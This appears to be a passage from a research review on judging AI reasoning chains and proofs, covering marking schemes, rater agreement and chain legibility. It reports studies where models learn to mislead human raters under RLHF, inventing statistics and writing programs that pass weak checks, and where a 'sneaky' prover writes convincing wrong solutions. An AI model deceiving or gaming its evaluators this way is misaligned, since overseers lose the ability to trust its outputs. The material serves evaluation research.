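Another approach is to score each step on several attributes. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) uses three. A step is relevant if it contributes to the solution, accurate if its calculations are correct, and consistent if it doesn't contradict earlier steps. In one example, a chain about concert tickets ends with the right total of $476 despite errors along the way. It begins by working out what a different customer paid, which is irrelevant. It later gives the discount per ticket as $0.02 after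 finding it to be $2, which is inconsistent, and then calculates 480 − 4 as 478, which is inaccurate.

With overall correctness added as a fourth attribute, the scores for the proof are:

| Step | Relevance | Consistency | Arithmetic | Overall correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap appears only in the last column. Step 2 is relevant, contradicts nothing and contains no false calculation, but its reason doesn't establish its conclusion. The paper describes its three attributes as necessary but not sufficient for a sound solution.

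Combining the attributes into one number can make the problem worse. In the paper, a language model checks each step several times for each attribute, and the step's score is the share of checks it passes. The chain's score for an attribute is the geometric mean of its step scores, and a weighted average combines the attributes. Suppose the checker calls step 5 of a five-step chain, the harmless example, relevant in only one of five samples and passes everything else. The relevance score is the fifth root of 0.2, or 0.72, and the unweighted average of the three attributes is 0.91. Deleting the example would raise that average to 1, even though the gap would remain.

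The full method also includes a score for how predictable the text is to the language model, and gives it twice the weight of any other attribute. With Falcon-40B-Instruct, an older open model, choosing one of 40 chains by the combined score gave a right answer on 45.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 40.5% for choosing the most predictable chain and 29.2% for choosing at random. The combined score beat predictability alone on six of nine datasets, including all three maths sets, where a program checked the arithmetic.

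A rubric assigns points to parts of the argument. For this proof, a rubric could give 1 point for the factorization, 1 for noting that both factors are even, 2 for showing that one of them is a multiple of 4, 2 for divisibility by 3, and 1 for combining the results. The proof earns 5 out of 7, losing 2 points for the missing reason. A rubric that treated the missing reason as a minor omission might deduct only 1 point, for a score of 6. In both cases, whoever writes the rubric decides how serious the gap is before marking starts.

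The total still doesn't show which part is missing. A proof that fills the gap in step 2 but asserts divisibility by 3 without argument would also get 5. To give useful feedback, a grader has to record the points for each part as well as the total.

### Marking schemes for individual problems

General instructions such as "deduct points for gaps" leave graders to decide what counts as progress on a particular problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) used a separate marking scheme for each of 145 competition problems. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the problems and their reference solutions. Each scheme lists checkpoints worth 7 points in total, reasons to deduct points, and observations too trivial to earn credit.

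The instructions for writing a scheme reserve at least 4 points for the main idea and critical steps, and at most 3 for routine work. If a problem has several valid solutions, the scheme can include a list of checkpoints for each. The grader scores only the list that gives the student the most points, so a student can't combine points from partial work on two methods.

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Its marking scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case. It then gives 2 points each for showing that two related polynomials lack the same term, deducing that another polynomial has two neighbouring zero coefficients, and proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. A proof that stops after the second step gets at most 3 points, and specific examples earn nothing.

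The automatically written schemes weren't always good. While developing the method, Ma and colleagues had experts review draft schemes, and the experts mainly complained that many gave partial credit for merely stating a lemma or formula. The drafts also tended to follow the official solution instead of crediting weaker but meaningful results reached another way. The experts judged about 85% of the final schemes reasonable and of high quality.

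Five experts with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam competition for undergraduates scored 435 proofs by the language models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used the marking schemes as detailed guides rather than rigid checklists, so that unexpected but valid methods could earn full credit. Two of them first scored 108 solutions independently, then discussed their disagreements to decide how to handle unusual cases.

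For 41% of the proofs, more than one expert gave a score, and the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. When two scores differed by more than one point, the experts explained their reasons and worked towards a consensus. They had to agree on whether a proof was incorrect (0), showed partial progress (1–3), was nearly complete (4–6) or was fully correct (7). The experts could consult an AI-generated judgement while grading, so their scores weren't fully independent of it.

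Ma and colleagues then compared several model graders with the experts. The results for o3 show what the marking scheme added:

| Material given to o3 | Average error, in points | Within one point of the experts | Average over-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 49.5% | 0.92 |
| Plus reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | 0.48 |
| Plus marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
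| Plus both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

The scheme helped more than the reference solution, both for o3 and for the five other models tested. Part of the benefit came from using the same scheme as the experts. With the reference solution alone, o3's average error was 1.33. Adding a new scheme generated by Gemini reduced it to 1.16, while adding the experts' scheme instead reduced it to 0.96. So roughly half of the improvement from the experts' scheme came from a better account of what deserves credit, and the rest came from matching how the experts divided the points.

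The finer scale also matters when a grader chooses between proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts scored them all. A grader that only marked proofs correct or incorrect chose proofs with an average expert score of 2.48. Their best grader, which scored proofs from 0 to 7, chose proofs averaging 4.14. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. A grader with two marks can't rank a nearly complete proof above a hopeless one if it marks both incorrect. But the better grader also had a marking scheme and a reference solution, and it took the median of five scores for each proof, so the scale may not account for the whole difference.

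### Why raters use the same scale differently

Suppose two raters both notice the gap in step 2 of the proof about primes. One thinks any reader could fill it and gives the proof 6 out of 7. The other thinks divisibility by 8 is central to the problem and gives it 4. They agree about the proof but disagree about what the scores mean. A third rater misses the gap and gives the proof 7. The first rater's score is closer to the third's than to the second's, even though the third rater has misunderstood the proof.

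A common remedy is to subtract each rater's average score and divide by the spread of their scores. This corrects for raters who are generally strict or who avoid the ends of the scale. It doesn't correct for a rater who is strict about gaps in reasoning but lenient about arithmetic, because it leaves each rater's ranking of the items unchanged.

Raters' written explanations provide information that their ratings lack. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses them to convert ratings on a four-level scale into scores from 0 to 100. Five crowdworkers rated each answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all of the relevant information in an article, and explained their choices. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether answers were complete was only 0.33.

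The raters' explanations showed that some of this disagreement was about how to apply the scale. In one case, several raters pointed out the same omission, that some sherpas might not return, but disagreed on whether it was minor or major. To rescale a rating, Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 the article, the rating, the explanation and any sentences the rater had marked as missing. They also gave it a rubric that deducted 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for a missing major part. They wrote this rubric after reading the explanations, so it could cover distinctions that the original four levels did not.

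Three experts rescaled 145 of the ratings by hand, using the same rubric, and their average served as the reference:

| Method | Average distance from the experts' score |
|---|---|
| Fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 for the four levels | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 with the explanation but no rubric | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with the explanation and the rubric | 8.1 |
| Average rubric-based GPT-4 score for each level | 8.4 |

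Without the rubric, GPT-4 did worse than the fixed scores, so an explanation isn't enough without a decision about how many points to deduct for each fault. The last row shows that most of the improvement came from better values for the four levels. Using each explanation reduced the average error by only 0.3 points more. The explanations did help rank answers within the "missing minor" level, but GPT-4 and the experts agreed much less about those in the "missing major" level.

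Rescaling barely changed the agreement between the original raters. The average rank correlation between pairs was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues consider this a success because they weren't trying to remove genuine differences of opinion. But it is disappointing for a team that wants more consistent scores, because the finer scale alone didn't produce them.

The same method might suit proofs. If both raters write "no reason given for 8", a rubric that deducts 2 points for that fault would change their scores from 6 and 4 to 5 each. The third rater's 7 would remain, because that rater's explanation wouldn't mention the gap. But this is an extrapolation, since completeness in answers about news articles differs from logical validity in a proof.

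### Clarity as ease of checking

Ma and colleagues scored only mathematical correctness, and left readability, clarity and elegance for later work. Clarity needs its own measure because a correct proof can still be confusing. Clarity is also particularly useful in a wrong proof, where it helps the reader find the error.

Researchers can measure a reasoning chain's clarity by asking raters how clear it is, or by testing whether raters can tell if it is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. They gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, and measured their accuracy and how long they took.

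Reinforcement learning on final answers alone made a model more accurate but its solutions harder to check. The solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate at checking them, especially on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably. Kirchner and colleagues therefore devised a training game with two models, a prover that writes solutions and a smaller verifier that judges them.

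A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles for each problem. In the helpful role, it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. The sneaky solutions show the verifier what subtle errors look like, so that it can't simply reward a confident style. Each round works as follows:

1. A new verifier learns to score solutions with right answers above those with wrong ones. It trains on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
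2. The prover starts again from its original state and learns, in both roles, to get high scores from this verifier.

The prover's reward depends on how its solutions compare with one another. Suppose it writes four solutions in the helpful role, and the verifier scores them 3, 1, −1 and −3, for an average of 0. Any solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1, even if it is correct. If the solution scored 3 is correct, its reward is 3. If the solution scored 1 is wrong, its reward is −1. In the sneaky role, these last two rewards would be −3 and 1.

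Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors became faster and better at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths. The game therefore preserved the original model's clarity while accuracy rose, but did not improve on it.

This clarity came with lower accuracy, a tradeoff that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only on final answers.

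The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the resulting solutions were hard for people to check.

Contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, although this result comes from a pilot test with design flaws. If it holds, solutions that mislead a small model also tend to mislead people in a hurry. These wrong solutions could read very smoothly, so a simple clarity rating might give high scores to the text that is hardest to check.

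Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another wrote a readable version. Kim and Lee tested this with small models. Their translator rewrites a fixed solver's chain so that a verifier can check it, while keeping the same answer. The translator earns more reward for a convincing solution when the solver is right, and loses reward for one when the solver is wrong.

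The solver got 57.0% of test problems right on its own and 56.9% with the translator. A single model trained on the original kind of game got 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model had no separate space to work through a problem before writing its solution, which may explain part of its poor result.

The study didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator only has to preserve the solver's answer, not its method, so it could give a clean argument that has little to do with how the solver reached that answer. Such an argument would help a reader verify the answer but not understand the solver.

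### Are the clearest chains the best ones?

Reasoning models now write much longer chains than the solutions in these experiments, and researchers have tried several ways to measure how legible those chains are. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose used a language model to rate the chains of 14 reasoning models. Many produced illegible passages before giving a readable answer, though Anthropic's Claude models were an exception. When Jose forced models to continue from only the legible parts of their chains, accuracy fell by 53%. Yet across repeated attempts at the same question, more legible chains were no more or less likely to be correct.

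*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Scott Emmons and colleagues, 2025) uses a model judge to score legibility and coverage separately. Coverage measures whether the chain includes the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The frontier models tested scored well on both, so reasoning models don't all become illegible.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about supplied texts, using four kinds of reasoning chain: DeepSeek-R1's own chains, summaries of those chains, explanations written afterwards, and verifiably correct chains generated by an algorithm. One hundred participants rated how interpretable each kind was. The models trained on R1's own chains performed best, but participants rated those chains the least interpretable.

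Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how much a chain helps a weaker model, instead of collecting ratings. They cut a strong model's chain off at various points and had a small model finish the solution. The chain's transfer utility is the small model's accuracy averaged over all the cut-off points. For a ten-step chain, the score is 0.8 if the small model can finish correctly from the third step onwards, but 0.2 if it can do so only from the ninth.

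A chain that states the answer in its first line would score very highly without showing any work. As a check, Roytburg and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the text before the answer first appeared, and the models' ranking stayed similar. They tested 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and compared chains only on problems that all 12 had solved. These are some of the results, with 1 as the best rank:

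| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, so the more accurate models tended to help weaker ones less. The relationship is loose, since Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the more accurate models, had the highest transfer utility, and the correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17.

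The table also shows a conflict between two ideas of clarity. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest chains and changed direction least often, but it had the lowest accuracy and only middling transfer utility. The chains that helped weaker models most were usually long and repetitive. People might well prefer the shorter ones, and the experiment doesn't show that chains a small model can continue are also clear to people.

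### How fluency stands in for correctness

A rater can tell within seconds whether a proof reads well, but checking it may take an hour or require knowledge that the rater lacks. If the rater gives only an overall score, the quick judgement can replace the slow one. Suppose two raters each score a polished proof with a fatal error from 0 to 10 for clarity and for correctness, then average their two scores. Both give it 9 for clarity. One finds the error and gives it 2 for correctness, so the overall score is 5.5. The other misses the error and gives it 8, so the overall score is 8.5. Anyone who sees only the overall scores might attribute the difference to taste. Separate scores would show that the raters disagree only about correctness.

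An overall score that counts correctness and clarity equally can teach a model to improve its wording rather than its reasoning, because a point for either is worth the same and wording is often easier to improve. Raters may also reward wording without being told to, as Wiegreffe and colleagues' acceptability ratings suggest.

Model graders also overrate flawed proofs that are presented well. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. It called one flawed proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points, but gave the same proof 1 point when it had both a reference solution and a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs whose scores differed most between these two setups, and found that 80% of them combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

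A marking scheme reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Even the best grader sometimes gave high marks to a proof with a false central claim because its sections and lemmas matched the scheme. A model trained on such scores could learn to imitate the layout of a good solution.

### What separate scores cost

A rater makes one judgement to give the proof about primes a verdict, five to apply the rubric, and 20 to score four attributes of each step. The time doesn't grow in proportion to the number of judgements, because the rater reads the proof only once and many of the marks are obvious. But every attribute needs a definition, and raters have to practise applying it.

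More marks also create more chances to disagree. Suppose two raters agree on each mark 90% of the time, independently of the other marks. They will agree on all five rubric marks 59% of the time, but on all 20 attribute marks only 12% of the time. An exact match on 20 marks is a much stricter test than a match on one verdict, so the lower figure doesn't mean the raters are less reliable. But a team still has to measure agreement for each attribute and drop those on which raters hardly agree.

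Scoring correctness and clarity separately doesn't guarantee that the two judgements are independent. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely related to be believable. A good general impression of a man had raised all his ratings, which is now called the halo effect. A rater who admires the writing in a proof may likewise score its logic too highly. Having different people score correctness and clarity would help prevent this, but each proof would then need at least two readers.

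A program can check arithmetic, so raters can concentrate on whether each step follows. If a training method needs a single number, correctness can act as a gate. In the reward that Zhang and colleagues used, a tidy chain with a wrong answer earned nothing. For proofs, clarity could count only if the proof scores at least 6 out of 7 for correctness.

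## How reliable are people as judges of reasoning?

Two raters can give a proof the same score and both be wrong, so consistency between raters has to be measured separately from accuracy. Researchers need only a second rater to measure consistency, but measuring accuracy requires a trustworthy record of the truth, such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests for a program.

### Agreement on results and on faults

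Raters agree much more about whether a solution reaches the right result than about what is wrong with it. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, had mathematicians grade language models' solutions to research-level problems. Normally, the author of a problem graded the solutions to it. To test reliability, several people independently graded solutions to 43 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of judgements. Graders agreed on the eight yes-or-no questions as follows:

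| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does the solution show understanding of the problem? | 81.5% |
| Does it make useful progress? | 75.9% |
| Does it cite invented theorems or papers? | 74.4% |
| Does it misunderstand a concept? | 74.0% |
| Does it contain a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Does it show mathematical insight? | 68.9% |
| Does it contain incorrect logic? | 66.7% |

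These are raw figures, so some of the agreement is due to chance. If every grader found incorrect logic in 40% of the solutions, two graders would agree 52% of the time by chance, and the observed 66.7% would correspond to a kappa of only 0.31. If every grader found invented theorems or papers in 15% of the solutions, two graders would agree 74.5% of the time by chance, slightly more than they did. Both rates are assumptions, chosen to be close to what graders reported for recent models on the benchmark.

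Graders also gave each solution a progress score from 0 to 3. Schmitt and colleagues report about 90% agreement on this score, but they count any two scores within one point of each other as agreeing. The scores matched exactly in 56.2% of cases. Two people choosing scores at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time.

Agreement on single steps can be just as weak. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) built the REVEAL dataset from about 1,200 chains. The questions cover general knowledge, sport and rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Five raters judged each step. If a step stated a fact, they checked whether a Wikipedia passage supported it (attribution). If a step drew a conclusion, they judged whether it followed from earlier steps.

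Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. Both values are near the top of the range Wiegreffe and colleagues found for preferences between unfiltered explanations, and well below the usual minimum of 0.667. Raw agreement was probably much higher, because most of the logical steps were sound. If 85% of the labels for logic were "correct", an alpha of 0.46 would mean two raters agreed on about 86% of steps.

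Jacovi and colleagues treated a chain as undecided if it contained any step on which no label received at least three of the five votes. They released these chains, 18% of the total, as a separate set of difficult cases.

### Where agreement is high

Much higher agreement is possible. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges mark more than 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The problems came mostly from high-school competitions, and the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs were each marked by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

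Since 43% of all the proofs were correct, chance agreement was about 51% and kappa was about 0.80. Uesato and colleagues' raters had nearly the same raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.34, because they saw only chains with right answers and accepted most of them, which made chance agreement higher.

The high kappa has other causes besides the even mix of good and bad proofs. Judges had to justify each verdict in writing, but the 90.4% measures only whether two judges gave the same verdict, so their reasons could differ without lowering it. Dekoninck and colleagues' written guidelines specified how many mistakes and what kinds of omission a correct proof could contain. The researchers revised these guidelines after four experienced judges tried them on about 300 proofs. The judges also had official solutions to many of the problems, and could decline to grade a proof that was beyond their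 expertise or too convoluted.

How often graders agree also depends on the material, as Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Seeing the Big Picture* with two kinds of handwritten schoolwork. On 288 arithmetic answers from Ghanaian middle-school pupils, human graders agreed nearly 100% of the time. The few disagreements were about conventions, such as whether to accept a simplified version of the answer.

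The second set consisted of 150 drawings by American elementary-school pupils, including number lines and geometric shapes. Two expert mathematics teachers independently marked each drawing as correct or incorrect. They agreed about 76% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.45. (Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but with only two possible marks it equals ordinary kappa.)

Teachers can check an arithmetic answer against a known value, but they have to interpret a drawing. Some pupils also wrote a correct calculation beside a wrong drawing, or the reverse. A teacher with only two marks available then has to decide whether the calculation or the drawing counts, much like a rater who has to weigh a sound method against a right answer.

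### Why raters disagree

Judges sometimes disagree because one of them overlooks an error, which clearer instructions can't prevent. When two judges in the Open Proof Corpus gave different verdicts, a coordinator looked for the reason and usually found an oversight of this kind. If oversights explain all of these disagreements, and judges missed errors independently, each judge accepted about 9% of the faulty proofs.

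The judges often didn't realize that their verdicts were uncertain. They could flag a verdict as uncertain but did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs, while pairs of judges disagreed on 9.6%. Many of the disagreements must therefore have been between two confident judges.

Other disagreements come from the text or the rules. Jacovi and colleagues examined the REVEAL steps that had no majority label and recorded possible reasons for the disagreement, sometimes several for one step. Among the 52 disputed logical steps, 42% involved a calculation or unit and 31% an unclear reference. Another 29% followed an invalid inference in an earlier step.

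That last group shows how one disagreement can cause more. Under the REVEAL rules, a logical step has no defined label if it follows an incorrect logical step. If two raters disagree about step 3, the one who accepts it must still judge step 4, but the other has no rule for doing so. Most of PRM800K avoids this problem because labeling stops at the first error.

The most common difficulty in the 199 disputed attribution steps, at 26%, was deciding how much general knowledge to bring to the passage. Suppose a step says a footballer played in Spain, and the passage says only that he played for Real Madrid. One rater will call the step supported, and another will object that the passage never mentions Spain. In 24% of the disputed steps, the difficulty was how the labels were defined, such as where full support ends and partial support begins.

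Experts can also hold different standards. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually kept to their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so an oversight can't explain why they still accepted it.

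The teachers who marked drawings probably disagreed for both reasons. They gave different marks to about 36 of the 150 drawings. Henkel and colleagues consider 10 to 20 of the drawings ambiguous enough for experts to legitimately disagree. If all of those were among the 36, they would account for between about a quarter and just over half of the disagreements.

### When raters make the same mistakes

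Dekoninck and colleagues used the agreement between their judges to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges give the same verdict when both are right or both are wrong. If each is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, then:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate p of about 5%. The calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently, which the agreement figure can't confirm. If 5% of the proofs contained a flaw so subtle that every judge missed it, the judges would agree on all of those proofs, and ordinary mistakes on the rest could still produce 90.4% agreement overall. Each judge would then be wrong on about 10% of the proofs, twice the estimate.

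There is some evidence that raters share mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had students judge whether programs written by a language model were correct. The students' judgements correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the truth (0.49).

If the students had made their mistakes independently, the correlation between two students' judgments would have been the product of their correlations with the truth, 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The actual correlation was more than twice that. In a pilot study, the students usually checked a program by running two or three simple tests on it. A program that passes simple tests but fails on large or unusual inputs would mislead most of them in the same way.

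This is one experiment on programs, so it doesn't give a correction for the 5% error rate in the Open Proof Corpus. But it shows that raters who use the same shortcuts can agree much more often than they are right.

### Accuracy under time limits

Wen and colleagues mainly asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on human approval, makes the model's mistakes harder to spot. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this training can make those answers more common.

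They tested this on two tasks, with 250 questions for each. The first, from the QuALITY dataset, was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task was to write a program for a problem from the APPS collection. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests.

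Both tasks had a reliable standard of correctness. Three to five readers without a time limit had settled the right answers to the QuALITY questions. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a general reward model, based on votes by users of a public chatbot website, and another with a reward model based on judgements of similar answers and arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which approximated how the students checked programs. The table compares raters' judgements before and after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

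| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers, but raters approved of them more often. With the task-specific reward, raters judged 58.5% of the answers wrongly, which is worse than chance. They didn't become less careful. In the reading task they used the full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, an average of 558 seconds instead of 540.

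Three minutes is too little time for most people to read the passages, though. They average about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take about a quarter of an hour. Raters had to search for relevant lines and rely on the model's argument for the rest. Even before training, they were wrong about more than 40% of the answers. The result therefore applies to capable people who can't check everything, and raters with more time might do much better.

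### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training caused much of the effect. For the reading task, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before the model saw it. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that the cuts had made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. The trained model therefore had no good way to find the correct answer and could earn rewards only by making its answer sound correct.

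They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model, which they prompted to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original set-up.

The cause of the difference isn't fully clear. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The other changes must therefore explain part of the difference.

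Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the reward models weren't given the passage because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information. They also found that training truncated roughly a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model.

This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, at least for the reading task, though Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They didn't repeat the study with human raters, and their objections concern how the models came to write persuasive wrong answers, not how people judged those answers. Raters accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers even though they could see the full passage. The experiment is still good evidence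 that hurried raters are easy to mislead, whatever produced the misleading text.

### Errors behind confident wording

The arguments that misled raters in the reading task were more consistent than the ones they had caught. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, it kept to one answer and supported it with selected or invented evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater cited them as a reason for accepting its answer.

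The trained model's programs misled raters differently. They had fewer functions and more complicated logic, so the students couldn't easily follow them and relied more on running tests. Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, while those from the original model usually failed the first. Raters whose other checks are weak can therefore miss an error in an unreadable solution as easily as in a fluent one.

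Experts grading research mathematics face a similar difficulty. Schmitt and colleagues describe solutions that are sound except for one false claim or one unjustified assumption that makes the problem much easier. The model typically states this step confidently, for example by saying that a "well-known result" implies it. Several models sometimes take the same shortcut, so a reader who compares their solutions may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. These observations come from reading solutions and graders' comments, so they don't show how often confident wording changed a grade.

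In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly by having language models write answers in more and less assertive styles. They found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors raters perceived. The sneaky solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier games also became harder for people to judge, though this was only a pilot result.

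Overconfident wording also seems to have divided the raters in REVEAL. Jacovi and colleagues list insufficient hedging as a complication in 13% of the disputed attribution steps. If a claim is qualified with "probably" in the passage but appears as fact in the chain, raters may disagree about whether the passage supports the step, because some will focus on the claim itself and others on how certain it sounds.

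### How small errors add up

Even a very accurate rater will often mislabel some part of a long chain. Suppose that a rater judges 97% of steps correctly and that mistakes are independent. The chance of labelling all 20 steps of a chain correctly is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
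| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

For a 95% chance of labelling a 20-step chain perfectly, the rater would have to be right on 99.7% of steps.

When a rater judges a whole chain, mistakes about individual steps lead to wrong rejections far more often than wrong acceptances. A rater who rejects a chain whenever any step looks wrong will reject 46% of sound 20-step chains. The same rater will accept a chain with one real error only by missing that error and raising no false alarm elsewhere, which happens less than 2% of the time. If half the chains are sound, nearly a third of the rejected ones will be sound.

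First-error labels are also less reliable when the error comes late. To label an error at step 20 correctly, the rater has to accept 19 sound steps and then catch the error, which again has a probability of 54%. For an error at step 1, the probability is 97%. If errors are equally likely at every step, the rater finds the right one about 74% of the time, and most of the wrong labels blame a sound step before the actual error.

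In practice, a rater's mistakes are not fully independent. A rater who labels 97% of steps correctly makes an average of six mistakes per ten 20-step chains. If all six are in one chain because the rater misunderstood the problem, the other nine chains have perfect labels. But a rater who tires during a long chain will make more mistakes towards the end, so accuracy measured on short chains could overestimate accuracy on long ones.

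Disagreements build up similarly in REVEAL. About 6% of its steps had no majority label, but 18% of its chains were undecided. The chains average 3.4 steps, so about 19% would contain at least one disputed step if such steps were scattered at random. The undecided chains were also longer, averaging 3.8 steps.

### What the remedies achieve

Many projects test raters before they start, which should keep out careless or unqualified people, but a short test measures accuracy only roughly. On a 30-question test with a pass mark of 75%, like the one for PRM800K's raters, someone whose true accuracy is 70% has a 28% chance of passing, and someone whose true accuracy is 80% has a 24% chance of failing. Jacovi and colleagues ran three pilot rounds to select and train their raters, but alpha stayed below 0.5. They had no unscreened group for comparison, so it is unknown how much the screening and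 training helped.

Having several people rate the same steps helps a great deal if they make different mistakes. When three independent raters are each right on 97% of steps, their majority is right on 99.7%, and the chance of labelling all 20 steps correctly rises from 54% to 95%. But if two-thirds of each rater's mistakes are shared by all three, the majority vote can correct only the remaining third, and the chance rises to just 66%. The correlations from Wen and colleagues' programming task suggest that shared mistakes are a serious concern.

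Adjudication also misses mistakes that both raters make, because the third person reviews only their disagreements. If the judges in the Open Proof Corpus were each wrong 5% of the time, independently, perfect adjudication of every disagreement would cut the error rate to 0.25%. If all the judges also missed subtle flaws in the same further 5% of proofs, more than 5% of the final labels would still be wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues had a second judge for only about a tenth of the proofs, so most of their labels depend on one person.

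In Henkel and colleagues' study, adjudication produced a consensus on nearly all the disputed drawings. That made the labels usable but doesn't prove they were right. For a truly ambiguous drawing, the final mark records only one of two reasonable opinions. Jacovi and colleagues kept all five labels for every step, so later researchers can see where raters disagreed.

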